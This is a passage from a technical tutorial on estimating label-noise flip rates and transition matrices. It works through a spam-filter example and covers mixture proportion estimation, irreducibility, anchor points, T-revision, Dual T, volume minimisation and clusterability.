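Regularisation, meaning any restriction that makes memorising harder, also helps. Feng and colleagues first trained a network on the images without labels, so that it could learn useful features with no wrong labels to memorise. They then trained on the noisy labels with forward correction and mixup, which blends pairs of examples and their labels. In this second stage they either froze the pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, or trained everything together.

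The frozen version did best where the noise was extreme. With 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 82.5%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary forward correction and 76.0% for DivideMix, a strong method that separates examples with suspect labels from the rest. With 20% noise, it reached only 88.1%, below the 95.6% of joint training and the 96.1% of DivideMix, because freezing the network limits how much it can learn as well as how much it can memorise.

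Real mistakes are a harder test than artificial flips. Clothing1M contains a million images from shopping websites, and roughly 38% of their labels are wrong. Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from a subset with both clean and noisy labels, and forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Feng and colleagues' joint training reached 72.2%, below the 74.8% of DivideMix, and their frozen version reached only 61.9%, worse than no correction. The largest gain came when Patrini and colleagues continued training their forward-corrected network on 50,000 correctly labelled images. It reached 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for a network trained on those images alone.

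## Estimating the flip rates with two classes

The corrections in the previous section assume that the provider knows the flip rates, 30% and 10%. Usually a provider has only the messages and their noisy labels. These do not determine the flip rates, however many messages there are, so every estimator relies on a further assumption about the two clean classes.

### Two accounts of the same labels

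Suppose the 10,000 messages come in three kinds: lottery messages, invoices, and replies to earlier mail. The provider can count the labels on each kind. The last two columns give two different accounts of how many messages are really spam.

| Kind | Messages | Marked spam | Really spam if the flip rates are 30% and 10% | Really spam if every label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 4,400 | 3,080 | 4,400 | 3,080 |
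| Invoices | 1,000 | 460 | 600 | 460 |
| Replies | 4,600 | 460 | 0 | 460 |

In the noisy account, every lottery message is spam and 30% of them carry the wrong label. In the error-free account, 30% of the lottery messages come from genuine lotteries, and 10% of the replies are spam. Both accounts produce the same labels in the same proportions, so collecting more messages cannot show which is correct. But the best filter blocks invoices in the noisy account, where 60% of them are spam, and lets them through in the error-free account, where 46% are.

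Many other accounts fit as well. Solving the earlier formula for the clean posterior gives

$$p(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x) - \rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-},$$

and a pair of flip rates is possible whenever this lies between 0 and 1 for every kind of message. The lowest noisy posterior in the table is 0.1, so $\rho_-$ can be at most 0.1. The highest is 0.7, so $\rho_+$ can be at most 0.3. Every pair of rates within those limits fits the data perfectly.

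Flip rates of 90% and 70% would also fit if the names "spam" and "legitimate" were swapped. The condition $\rho_+ + \rho_- < 1$ rules out this solution but does not narrow the choice among the smaller rates.

More labels per message help only if there are enough of them. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) finds that when annotators' errors are independent given the true class, one annotator is generally not enough to determine the error rates. Two are generally not enough either, unless the learner can also use a score for each example. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports that the noise rates in multiclass problems also cannot be identified without further structural assumptions.

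### Each noisy class as a mixture

The standard approach treats the messages marked spam and the messages marked legitimate as two collections, each contaminated by the other class. Of the 4,000 messages marked spam, 500 are legitimate, or 12.5%. Of the 6,000 marked legitimate, 1,500 are spam, or 25%. Let $P_S$ and $P_L$ be the distributions of content in real spam and real legitimate mail, and $M_S$ and $M_L$ the distributions among messages with each label. Then

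$$M_S = 0.875\,P_S + 0.125\,P_L, \qquad M_L = 0.75\,P_L + 0.25\,P_S .$$

Each equation contains two unknown distributions. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, remove one of them by substitution. Solving the right-hand equation for $P_L$ and inserting the result in the left-hand one, and then doing the same with the roles exchanged, gives

$$M_S = \tfrac56\,P_S + \tfrac16\,M_L, \qquad M_L = \tfrac57\,P_L + \tfrac27\,M_S .$$

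Counting the messages shows why this works. A sixth of the 4,000 messages marked spam is about 667. If those 667 have the same make-up as the messages marked legitimate, they consist of 500 legitimate messages and 167 spam. Those 500 are all the legitimate messages that were marked spam, so the remaining 3,333 are all spam.

Each equation now has one unknown distribution and one that the provider can sample. Mixture proportion estimation is the task of estimating $\kappa$ in such a mixture, $F = (1-\kappa)\,G + \kappa H$, given samples from $F$ and $H$ but none from $G$. Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied this problem in 2010, and Scott and others applied it to label noise in 2013.

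Once the provider has both proportions, arithmetic returns the flip rates. With $a = 1/6$ for the messages marked spam and $b = 2/7$ for those marked legitimate, the contaminated shares are

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{1-ab} = \frac{5/42}{40/42} = 12.5\%, \qquad \frac{b(1-a)}{1-ab} = \frac{10/42}{40/42} = 25\% .$$

The collections therefore hold $3{,}500 + 1{,}500 = 5{,}000$ spam messages, of which 1,500 are marked legitimate, so $\rho_+ = 0.3$. Likewise, 500 of the 5,000 legitimate messages are marked spam, so $\rho_- = 0.1$.

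### The smallest ratio

Rewriting the problem does not remove the ambiguity. If a sixth of $M_S$ can consist of $M_L$, so can a tenth, with the rest of that share counted as part of the unseen $G$. In the error-free account the proportion is zero and $G$ is $M_S$ itself. Only the largest possible value of $\kappa$, called the maximal proportion of $H$ in $F$, follows from the data. It has a simple formula:

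$$\kappa(F \mid H) = \inf_{A:\,H(A)>0} \frac{F(A)}{H(A)},$$

the smallest ratio that the two distributions reach over any region $A$ of possible messages.

To prove this, suppose $F$ contains a share $\kappa$ of $H$. Then $F(A) \ge \kappa H(A)$ in every region $A$, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed any of the ratios. Conversely, if $\kappa$ equals the smallest ratio, then $F - \kappa H$ is never negative, and dividing it by $1-\kappa$ gives a valid distribution for $G$.

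In the example, the ratios are:

| Kind | Share of the messages marked spam | Share of the messages marked legitimate | Spam share ÷ legitimate share | Legitimate share ÷ spam share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 77.0% | 22.0% | 3.50 | **0.286** |
| Invoices | 11.5% | 9.0% | 1.28 | 0.783 |
| Replies | 11.5% | 69.0% | **0.167** | 6.00 |

The smallest values are 1/6, among the replies, and 2/7, among the lottery messages. The ratio for a region that combines several kinds of message is an average of their ratios, so no region gives a smaller value for either.

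Scaling $M_L$ to fit $M_S$ as closely as possible overall tends to overestimate the proportion when the classes overlap, according to *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025). In the table, a least-squares fit gives 0.49 instead of 0.167, because it counts lottery messages from real spam as part of $M_L$. Du Plessis and colleagues correct this by ruling out any scaling that would remove more of some kind of message than the mixture contains, which leads back to the smallest ratio.

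### Irreducibility

The maximal proportion is the true one if the unseen distribution $G$ contains no share of $H$. Blanchard and colleagues then call $G$ irreducible with respect to $H$. For label noise they need the condition in both directions, so neither real spam nor real legitimate mail can be a mixture that includes some of the other. Together with flip rates that add up to less than 1, this singles out one solution, at the corner of the range of possible accounts, where the flip rates are the highest that the data allow and the clean classes differ most.

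Equivalently, the clean posterior must come arbitrarily close to 1 for some messages and to 0 for others, though the classes may overlap heavily elsewhere. The noisy account meets this condition because its lottery messages are all spam and its replies are all legitimate. The error-free account does not, because every kind of message in it is between 10% and 70% spam.

Irreducibility can hold even when the two classes cover the same range of messages. Suppose each message has a numerical score, and the scores of spam and of legitimate mail follow bell curves with the same width but different centres. Far enough out on either side, one class becomes negligible compared with the other, so irreducibility holds in both directions. If one curve is twice as wide as the other, the wider class is never negligible compared with the narrower one. It then contains a share of the narrower class equal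 to $\tfrac12 e^{-d^2/6}$, where $d$ is the distance between the centres in units of the narrower width. This share is 11% at a distance of 3 and 0.1% at a distance of 6, and a violation that small may do little harm.

Blanchard and colleagues also argue that irreducibility is the only sensible general choice. They consider rules that turn two noisy distributions into flip rates and clean classes, and prove that only the rule that picks the irreducible solution meets four requirements. The rule must apply to every pair of distinct distributions, treat the two classes alike, and never make its estimated rates jump when the true rates change slightly. If it accepts two classes as clean, it must also recover them after someone mixes in a little noise. The rule "every label is right" fails the last requirement because it would accept the newly mixed classes as clean too.

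This theorem concerns rules for arbitrary data, and a particular mailbox may still violate the condition. The provider cannot check this either. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that irreducibility is a property of $G$, and there are no samples from $G$. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) likewise treats irreducibility as an assumption about hidden components, not as something to test directly.

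### Estimating the smallest ratio from a sample

If the provider knew that the smallest ratio lies among the replies, it could estimate that ratio by dividing 460/4,000 by 4,140/6,000, which gives 0.167 with a standard error of about 0.007. Finding the right region is harder, because a search for the smallest ratio also picks up regions where the ratio is low by chance. If the provider split the 4,600 replies into 100 groups of 46 and the true flip rate were 10%, at least one group would almost certainly contain no more than one message marked spam, which would suggest a flip rate of about 2% or less.

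The estimator that Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2010 guards against this with margins of error. It takes a family of regions, such as all balls in the space of messages, and calculates

$$\hat\kappa = \min_{A} \frac{\hat F(A) + \varepsilon_F}{\hat H(A) - \varepsilon_H},$$

where $\hat F(A)$ and $\hat H(A)$ are the shares of the two samples that fall in $A$. The margins $\varepsilon_F$ and $\varepsilon_H$ shrink as the samples grow and increase with the richness of the family. With high probability the result is never below the maximal proportion. If the families become rich enough as the data grow, it also converges to the maximal proportion, whatever the distributions are.

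These margins are far too wide for the provider. Even for the simplest family, which contains only the three kinds of message, they are 0.197 for the 4,000 messages marked spam and 0.165 for the 6,000 marked legitimate. The estimate for the replies is then $(0.115 + 0.197)/(0.690 - 0.165) = 0.59$, more than three times the true value. With ten million messages, the estimate would be 0.18.

Under irreducibility alone, no estimator can guarantee a fixed rate of convergence for all distributions, because the smallest ratio may be approached only in regions so rare that a sample seldom reaches them. In the example of two bell curves of equal width, the useful region is where the density of spam is at most 1% of the density of legitimate mail. That region holds about 10% of the legitimate mail if the centres are two standard deviations apart, but only about one legitimate message in 50,000 if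 they are one standard deviation apart.

A stronger assumption, the anchor-set condition, rules this out. It requires a region that contains a definite share of $H$ and none of $G$. For the provider, this means one kind of message that is never spam, such as the replies in the example, and another that is always spam, such as the lottery messages, both common enough to appear in the sample. The error of the ratio estimator then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller sample. Because the estimate depends only on the labels in one or two regions, a poisoner who can find those regions can distort it by changing labels there.

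### Classifier scores

Searching over all balls is impractical for data with many features. Instead, the provider trains a classifier to tell messages marked spam from messages marked legitimate, which gives each message a single score, and searches only the regions below some score. If the score equals the noisy posterior exactly, this restriction loses nothing, because the ratio of the two distributions increases with the posterior and is therefore smallest at the lowest scores.

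Blanchard and colleagues train the classifier on 20% of the data and count messages below each threshold in the other 80%, so that the counts do not reflect memorised labels. They also replace the wide theoretical margins with exact binomial confidence limits. For the replies, where the true ratio is 0.167, such limits at 95% confidence would give an estimate of about 0.18, compared with 0.59 with the theoretical margins.

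Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, use the margin only to choose the threshold. Their method, Best Bin Estimation, adds to each ratio a penalty inversely proportional to the share of $H$ in the region, picks the threshold with the smallest total, and reports the ratio there without the penalty. With the provider's sample sizes, the penalty is about 0.06 for a region that holds 69% of the messages marked legitimate and about 6 for one that holds 0.7%, so the method never picks a tiny region. The estimate is accurate if the classifier puts a reasonable number of messages from $H$ in a part of the scale where there are almost none from $G$. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the method to estimate how common one class is in unlabelled data.

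A shorter method takes the flip rates directly from the extremes of the noisy posterior. Under irreducibility, its lowest value is $\rho_-$ and its highest is $1-\rho_+$, which are 0.1 and 0.7 in the example. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) therefore estimates each rate as the minimum of a fitted posterior over the sample. With many classes, the same step gives a whole row of the transition matrix. However, the method depends on the single most extreme prediction, so one overconfident output can ruin the estimate.

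Blanchard and colleagues compared this method with score regions on data whose labels they had corrupted themselves. They used artificial waveforms and handwritten digits, and replaced the extremes with the 1st and 99th percentiles to reduce the influence of outliers. Each cell gives the share of wrong labels in the two noisy classes:

| Data | True shares | Score regions | Extremes of the posterior |
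|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 10%, 25% | 9.8%, 27.9% | 19.2%, 13.9% |
| Waveforms | 15%, 5% | 14.4%, 5.9% | 3.7%, 8.3% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 10%, 25% | 13.3%, 25.7% | 10.7%, 5.6% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 15%, 5% | 16.3%, 6.0% | 1.9%, 4.8% |

The score-region estimates were within about three percentage points every time. The estimates in the last column are worse, but part of their error may come from a mistake in the paper. The printed formulas that convert the extremes into shares appear to have the two classes swapped. Given the example's values of 0.1, 0.7 and 40% marked spam, they return 12.5% for the messages marked legitimate and 25% for those marked spam, which is the wrong way round. Swapping the two figures puts the larger share in the right class in all four rows of the table. The estimates are then still off by one to fourteen points, mostly on the low side.

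### Kernel embedding

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, object that estimating a probability for every possible message is a roundabout way to find one number. Their method tests candidate proportions directly. Solving the mixture equation for the unseen distribution gives

$$G = \lambda F + (1-\lambda)H, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}.$$

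For $\kappa = 1/6$, the distribution of real spam is 1.2 times that of messages marked spam minus 0.2 times that of messages marked legitimate. The share of replies in real spam is then $1.2 \times 11.5\% - 0.2 \times 69\% = 0$, as it should be. If the first weight, $\lambda$, were 1.3 and the second 0.3, the share would be −5.75%, which is impossible. The right $\lambda$ is the largest one that still gives a valid distribution.

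With real messages, which do not fall into three neat kinds, the method needs a way to measure how far a candidate is from being valid. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two messages. Each sample is represented by its average similarity to every possible message, which makes it a point in a space of functions. The procedure is then as follows:

1. For a given $\lambda$, calculate the point $\lambda F + (1-\lambda)H$ from the two samples.
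2. Find the closest point that corresponds to a genuine distribution, meaning a weighted average of the sampled messages with no negative weights. This is a standard quadratic optimisation problem.
3. Record the distance $d(\lambda)$. In an infinite sample it is zero up to the true $\lambda$ and rises from there.
4. Use binary search to find where the slope of $d$ passes a threshold, and convert that $\lambda$ back to $\kappa$.

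The guarantee requires a separability condition, a version of the anchor-set condition for functions. The kernel must be able to express some function whose average over $G$ is close to the function's minimum and whose average over $H$ is clearly higher. If the average over $G$ equals the minimum, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a flexible kernel such as the Gaussian, the anchor-set condition guarantees convergence but not a specific rate.

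The theory is of little use at the provider's scale. Even with a comfortable separation of 0.5 and the best threshold, the theorem applies with 95% confidence only when the smaller collection has at least about 58,000 messages. The best threshold also depends on the unknown proportion, so Ramaswamy and colleagues set it by rules of thumb. Their method still did about as well as its rivals or better on five of the six datasets they tested, using 400 to 3,200 examples from each. The six included Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails.

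Yao and colleagues later compared such methods on nine datasets, with 800 to 3,200 examples. The average error in the proportion was 0.12 for the better kernel variant, 0.16 for score regions, and 0.31 for an older estimator by Elkan and Noto that is correct only if the classes do not overlap. Errors of this size matter, but correction still helps. If the provider overestimates the proportion of 1/6 by 0.1 and gets the other one right, the estimate of $\rho_-$ becomes 15%. The filter then blocks messages with a spam probability above 0.54 instead of 0.50. Without correction, the threshold would be 0.67.

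### When irreducibility fails

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes three applications in which the assumption is false. In gamma-ray detection, background radiation covers all the energies that the source of interest emits. In marketing, no customer is certain to buy a product, whatever the company knows about them. In public health, people often do not report conditions such as smoking, so no group is certain to report. Email may be similar, since spammers hijack genuine accounts and copy genuine conversations.

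Dividing the mixture equation by $H$ and taking the smallest ratio shows the size and direction of the error:

$$\kappa(F \mid H) = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,\kappa(G \mid H).$$

The second term is never negative, so an estimator that converges to the maximal proportion can only overestimate the true one. The provider therefore mistakes real ambiguity for wrong labels. If the error-free account is true, the estimators still return flip rates of 30% and 10%, because the data are the same. The provider then lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 and blocks all the invoices, 54% of which are legitimate. Correction does harm in this case, and noise-ignorant training would have been right.

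A violation shifts the cut-off only if it changes the two estimated flip rates by different amounts. If the true rates are 30% and 10%, but the most suspicious kind of message is only 95% spam and the safest kind is still 5% spam, the estimates are 33% and 13%. The cut-off on the probability of a spam label depends only on the difference between the rates, so it stays at 0.4. If instead the most suspicious kind is always spam and the safest kind is 25% spam, the estimates are 30% and 25%. The filter then blocks only messages whose true spam probability is above 0.625, rather than 0.5, and the correction removes only a quarter of the cut-off error caused by ignoring the noise.

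### Regrouping and subsampling

Yao and colleagues respond by changing the problem so that irreducibility holds. They find a region $A$ where $G$ is rarest relative to $H$ and count the part of $G$ that lies in $A$ as part of $H$. The rest of $G$ has no mass in $A$, so $A$ is now an anchor set. The proportion to estimate becomes slightly larger because $H$ has grown, but the bias falls from $(1-\kappa)\,\kappa(G \mid H)$ to $(1-\kappa)\,G(A)$. If $A$ holds a fifth of $H$, the new bias is one fifth of the original.

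This works only in theory, since nobody can tell which messages came from $G$. In practice they take the 10% of the sample from $F$ that looks most like $H$, copy it into the sample from $H$, and run any existing estimator. This reduced the average error over the nine datasets for all five estimators they tried, for example from 0.157 to 0.136 for score regions and from 0.117 to 0.111 for the better kernel variant.

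Zhu and colleagues show that the practical version differs from the theory because copying messages from $F$ always lowers the estimate, whether or not it was too high. In the example, where irreducibility holds, the provider would copy 400 replies marked spam into the 6,000 messages marked legitimate. The share of replies there rises from 69.0% to 70.9%, and the smallest ratio falls from 0.167 to 0.162, below the correct value. The error is small, but it suggests that regrouping gains accuracy partly by lowering estimates that happen to be too high.

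Their own method, subsampling, uses extra knowledge about part of the data. Suppose the provider has a sample of verified spam and wants to estimate the proportion of spam in a new batch of 1,000 messages. Half the batch consists of lottery messages, 80% of them spam. The other half is 20% spam, so the true proportion is 50%. Lottery messages make up 50% of the batch and 80% of the verified spam. Dividing each message type's share of the batch by its share of the verified spam gives a smallest ratio of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. This estimate is too high because some lottery messages are legitimate.

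Suppose staff have checked some lottery messages and know that 80% are spam. The provider keeps each lottery message in the batch with probability 0.8, which leaves about 400 of the 500, and keeps everything else. The reduced batch has 900 messages, 44.4% of them lottery messages, and the smallest ratio is $0.444/0.8 = 0.556$. Multiplying by the 90% of messages kept gives 0.5, the true proportion. If the provider knows only that at most 90% of lottery messages are spam, the estimate is 0.5625, still closer to the truth than 0.625. Zhu and colleagues prove that a valid upper bound never increases the bias given unlimited data.

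In their main experiments, which all used data that violate irreducibility, subsampling beat both the original estimator and its regrouped version in 37 of 40 comparisons. In additional experiments where irreducibility holds, regrouping made the estimates worse and subsampling did not. The comparison favoured subsampling, because it used labelled examples or domain knowledge that the other methods lacked. The researchers also had to work out a suitable bound separately for each application.

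The same kind of knowledge can correct flip rates directly. Suppose an audit sample, a small set of messages whose labels staff have rechecked, shows that 95% of lottery messages and 5% of replies are spam. The noisy posteriors of 0.7 and 0.1 give two equations, $\rho_- + 0.95\,(1-\rho_+-\rho_-) = 0.7$ and $\rho_- + 0.05\,(1-\rho_+-\rho_-) = 0.1$. Solving them gives $\rho_+ = 26.7\%$ and $\rho_- = 6.7\%$, instead of 30% and 10%.

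If clean samples of both classes are available, the provider needs no bound. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, use those samples to estimate the overlap between the classes and correct for it. In the batch of 1,000, the maximal proportion of spam in legitimate mail is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The legitimate share of the batch is therefore $(1-0.625)/(1-0.25) = 0.5$, which is again correct. Beyond the clean samples, the method requires only that the two classes differ.

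### Independent features instead of irreducibility

The most recent alternative replaces irreducibility with an assumption that can be checked against noisy data. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) look for two features that are independent within a class, for instance whether a message contains a link and whether the sender is new. These features are correlated in a mixture of the classes, because links and new senders are both more common in spam. If the features are independent within each class and a share $t$ of the collection is spam, their covariance is proportional to $t(1-t)$, which is zero only when the collection contains a single class.

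The provider can therefore form $\lambda M_S + (1-\lambda)M_L$ for different values of $\lambda$ and look for the values that make the covariance zero. The example has two solutions, $\lambda = 1.2$ for pure spam and $\lambda = -0.4$ for pure legitimate mail, which together determine both flip rates. The method does not require any kind of message to belong to one class with certainty. The estimate becomes less precise as the two noisy collections become more alike, and it fails if the features do not distinguish the classes.

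Hirose and colleagues also provide a statistical test of the independence assumption that uses only the two noisy collections. The test would probably matter for email, because messages from one spam campaign tend to share both their sender and their wording. Features that look unrelated may therefore be strongly correlated within spam, and the point where the covariance is zero would then be in the wrong place.

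## Estimating the transition matrix with many classes

A provider with more than two classes has to estimate a whole table of flip rates. Suppose the 5,000 legitimate messages consist of 2,500 newsletters and 2,500 personal messages. As before, 30% of spam carries a legitimate label and 10% of legitimate mail carries the label spam, but the errors now spread over three classes:

| True class | Marked spam | Marked newsletter | Marked personal |
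|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Newsletter | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Personal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The provider sees 4,000 messages marked spam, 3,250 marked newsletter and 2,750 marked personal. As with two classes, many tables fit the same labels equally well, so every estimator needs a further assumption or some clean data.

### Reading the rows from anchor points

Under class-conditional noise, the noisy posterior of a message is a weighted average of the rows of $T$, and the weights are its clean class probabilities:

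$$\tilde p(x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\,T_i ,$$

where $T_i$ is row $i$. An anchor point belongs to one class with certainty, so its noisy posterior is simply that class's row. Patrini and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels without correction, so that it predicts the probability of each label.
2. For each class, find the message to which the network gives the highest probability of that label.
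3. Copy all the predicted probabilities for that message into the row for that class.

If a lottery message is certainly spam and the network is accurate, the network predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which is the first row of the table.

Step 2 works only if each label is more common on its own class than on any other. Suppose 45% of spam carried the label newsletter, but only 40% of newsletters did. The procedure would then find the highest probability of that label on a spam message and copy the wrong row.

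### How one message spoils a row

A row estimated from a single message can be wrong because the message is not a true anchor point or because the network predicts the wrong probabilities for it. The table shows an example of each error and how it affects a different message that is really 60% likely to be spam and 40% likely to be a newsletter. The other two rows of $T$ are correct throughout.

| Spam row comes from | Marked spam | Marked newsletter | Marked personal | Estimated spam probability of the 60% message |
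|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true anchor point with accurate predictions | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A message that is 80% spam and 20% newsletter | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| A true anchor point with overconfident predictions | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The false anchor point makes spam labels look less reliable than they are, so the filter blocks any mixture of spam and newsletter that is more than 40% spam. Overconfidence has the opposite effect, so the filter gives the message that is 60% spam a 52% chance of being a newsletter and lets it through.

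Even small errors in the transition matrix can change which class looks most likely. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, give a five-class example in which they change two entries in one row, about 2% of the matrix by total size. The most likely class for one input then switches from the fourth, with a probability of 30%, to the third, with a probability of 28%.

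Overconfidence is common, because nothing in training limits the network's predicted probability for the label spam to 70%, the highest possible chance of that label. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* shows that networks are considerably more overconfident about noisy labels than about clean ones. To guard against outliers on CIFAR-10, Patrini and colleagues use the image at the 97th percentile of confidence instead of the most confident one, but on CIFAR-100 they use the most confident. Choosing between these requires clean data or prior knowledge.

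More data reduces the error only slowly. For a posterior with smoothness $\alpha$ and inputs with $d$ features, the error of the best possible estimate at a single point can shrink as slowly as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and only 10 features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many messages, compared with four times as many for a simple count.

### T-revision: adjusting the matrix during training

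Xia and colleagues start from the anchor-point estimate and revise it. Their method, T-revision, builds $\hat T$ from the messages classified most confidently. It then trains a classifier with importance weights that depend on the classifier's predictions and the matrix. Finally, it replaces $\hat T$ with $\hat T + \Delta T$ and learns the correction $\Delta T$ together with the classifier, at a very small learning rate. Training stops when the error on held-out noisy labels is lowest.

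They reason that a good matrix should make the estimated clean loss small, but this is a heuristic. Their theorem bounds the gap between the training and test values of the weighted loss, but not the distance between the revised matrix and the true one.

In their experiments with 50% symmetric noise, the revision raised the accuracy of reweighted training from 80.2% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.0% to 50.2% on CIFAR-100. They also removed the 20% of images in each class that were easiest to classify, which included most of the likely anchor points. Accuracy fell both with and without revision, but revision still raised it from 77.7% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10.

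Xia and colleagues did not force the revised entries to stay valid probabilities. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in a student project, *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?*, that negative entries can produce negative losses and unstable training.

### Dual T: counting labels among similar predictions

In *Dual T*, Yao and colleagues (2020) keep the anchor points but rely less on the predicted probabilities. They write $T$ as a product of two matrices. The first holds the network's predictions at the anchor points. For the second, they sort the training messages by the network's top prediction and count the labels in each group.

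Take the overconfident prediction of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. If the classes are easy to tell apart, the messages that the network classifies as spam are nearly all spam, and about 70% of them carry that label. The counts then reproduce the true table, and the estimated spam row is

$$0.95\,(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1) + 0.04\,(0.1,\,0.8,\,0.1) + 0.01\,(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8) = (0.67,\,0.22,\,0.11).$$

This is close to the truth, but the same calculation goes wrong if the network is accurate. Its predictions at the anchor points would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the product would count the noise twice, giving a spam row of 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17. The theorem behind Dual T does not cover this case, because it assumes that the error in the predicted probabilities is at least as large as the error from counting and from fitting the labels.

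In practice the predictions are usually poor enough for the method to help. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, replacing the anchor-point matrix with the Dual T matrix raised the accuracy of forward correction from 65.3% to 69.9%. On CIFAR-100, however, the Dual T matrix was sometimes worse than the anchor-point matrix when the training set was small, because each class had too few images for reliable counts.

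### Volume minimisation: the smallest enclosing triangle

With three classes, the noisy label probabilities of a message add up to 1, so each message is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one label. These probabilities are a weighted average of the rows of $T$, so every message lies inside a smaller triangle with those rows as its corners. In the example, the smaller triangle covers 42% of the full one, a share equal to the determinant of $T$.

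A matrix fits the labels only if its triangle encloses all the messages. This rules out triangles that are too small, such as the one built from a false anchor point, which leaves out the true anchor points. Triangles that are too large can still fit, and the full triangle, which corresponds to every label being right, always does.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, choose the smallest enclosing triangle. They do this by training the classifier and the matrix together, with a small multiple of $\log\det T$ added to the forward loss. With two classes the determinant is $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$, so the smallest enclosing shape gives the highest flip rates the data allow, as assuming irreducibility does.

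With three or more classes, the method can recover $T$ under a weaker condition than having anchor points. Li and colleagues prove that it is enough for the clean posteriors to be "sufficiently scattered". For three classes, this means roughly that the clean posteriors must surround the circle that touches the middle of each side of the triangle of all possible posteriors. For example, it is enough if some messages have an 80% probability of being spam and a 20% probability of being a newsletter, others have the reverse, and the other two pairs of classes have similar mixtures. No message has to belong to one class with certainty, but for each class, some messages must be certain not to belong to it.

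Li and colleagues compared the method with its predecessors. In the rows for pair flips, 45% of each class moves to one other class. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Data and noise | Forward correction with anchor points | T-revision | Dual T | Volume minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 74.8 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair flips | 77.4 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 88.5 |
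| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 41.9 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair flips | 36.9 | 41.6 | 47.6 | 58.9 |

The gains are large for pair flips and small for symmetric noise. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, volume minimisation reached 72.4% accuracy and T-revision 71.0% when trained only on noisy labels. Li and colleagues think the remaining bottleneck is estimating the noisy posterior.

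Total variation regularisation is a closely related method. Label noise makes the class probabilities of different examples more alike. For example, a message that is certainly spam and one that is certainly a newsletter have a total variation distance of 1 between their clean probabilities, but only 0.6 between their noisy ones. The method therefore chooses the matrix that keeps the predicted clean probabilities as far apart as possible. Its proof assumes that the data contain anchor points, but the provider does not have to find them.

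A statistical model can also replace anchor points. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* assumes that the log ratio of two class densities is a linear function of chosen features. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, this assumption determines $T$, but choosing the wrong features can give a wrong matrix.

### Clusterability: agreement among neighbours

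*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) estimates $T$ from the labels of similar examples. A network turns each message into a list of features, and for each message the method finds the two others with the most similar features. It assumes that all three have the same true class and that their labels flip independently, so the labels are three draws from one row of $T$.

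The two-class example shows why three labels are enough. The probability that one message is marked spam is 0.40. The probability that a message and its nearest neighbour are both marked spam is $0.5 \times 0.7^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.25$, and for all three messages it is $0.5 \times 0.7^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.172$. The provider can measure these three frequencies, and there are three unknowns: the share of spam and the two flip rates. If $s$ is the sum and $t$ the product of the two probabilities of a spam label, then

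$$0.25 = 0.4\,s - t, \qquad 0.172 = 0.25\,s - 0.4\,t .$$

The solution is $s = 0.8$ and $t = 0.07$, which gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, so the flip rates are 30% and 10%.

For any number of classes, the method counts every combination of three labels and searches for the matrix and class shares that best reproduce the counts. Zhu, Song and Liu prove that the solution is unique if $T$ is invertible and each class most often keeps its own label. The method uses most of the training set, so its error can shrink much faster than the error of methods that depend on a few anchor points.

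The assumption fails when some examples are ambiguous. In the mailbox of lottery messages, invoices and replies, 60% of the invoices are spam, so neighbouring invoices often have different true classes. The equations then give flip rates of 31.8% and 11.2%. The error in these estimates is small because only a tenth of the mail is ambiguous.

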